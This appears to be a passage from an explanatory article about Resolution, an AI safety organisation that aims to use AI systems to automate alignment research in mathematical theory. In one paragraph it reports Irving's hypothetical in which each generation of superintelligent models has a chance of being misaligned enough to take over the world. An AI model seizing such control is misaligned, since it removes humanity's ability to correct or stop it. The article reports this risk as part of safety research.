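The founders thought AI systems could now do much of the work, for two reasons. Coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, so they could run experiments. Models had also begun to make progress in mathematical research. The founders' example was the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

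The founders expect AI models to help theory more than experiments, because a proof can be checked. As they put it, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A model that produces many bad ideas is still useful if a reliable filter removes them. Irving added that models learn best on tasks where a machine can check the answer.

Several open problems in SLT look suitable for AI models to work on. Models could try to prove that short sampling chains give the right LLC, or calculate exact coefficients for more kinds of network. They could also search for sampler settings at each new model size, a task that had taken up researchers' time at Timaeus. Kosoy's question of what is special about neural networks is less suitable, because nobody knows what form the answer should take. The founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that machines don't yet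 have the judgement of the best human researchers. They also conceded that their theorems would be about toy models. A proof can be correct and still not apply to a real network, so they also plan to test their theories by experiment.

Irving hopes that the mathematics will turn out to be shallow. If the field needs only a good way to model the problem, researchers might find one within six months or a year, but if it needs decades of deep theory, there won't be time. SLT doesn't fit this hope well, since it took roughly two decades to develop and still leaves open the questions that matter most for large models.

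The founders said they were not confident that automation would work in time, even with AI systems that were trying to help. They referred readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) for a fuller account of the problems. Irving, who described the paper as joint work, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks alignment is harder to automate than capabilities. In his example, each new generation of superintelligent models has a 20 per cent chance of being weaker than intended and a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned enough to take over the world. Developers would notice a weak model and try again, but they may get no second attempt after a takeover. Over five generations, they would lose about one to weak models, but they would have only about a one in three chance of avoiding a takeover.

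There is some evidence that automation works on easier problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) covers ten known kinds of failure, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. It compares the automated researchers with 28 human ones, each of whom had written a paper on the relevant failure. The paper doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and it cautions that the results might not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Resolution needs automation to succeed at that kind of work.

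Some of the people who joined Resolution have doubts too. By early September 2026 it had a team for agent foundations, which tries to build a mathematical theory of minds and goals. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it wasn't clear how much AI would speed up the team's research, but that it was worth trying. He had also worried that work on automation might make AI systems more capable and leave less time. His best guess was that Resolution would only use existing capabilities and avoid research that might improve them, but he didn't want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else the organisation does.

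Samin raised much the same worry about developmental interpretability in 2023, when Timaeus didn't publish by default. Resolution does publish by default, and quickly, after checking whether the work could be misused. Irving also wants it to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones and to publish them as they come, because others could learn from an obstacle where to look for a solution, or see it as a reason to slow down.

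Gillen thinks that most AI safety research, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. Irving also wants a delay, and answered "Now" when Reed asked him about the right time to slow down.
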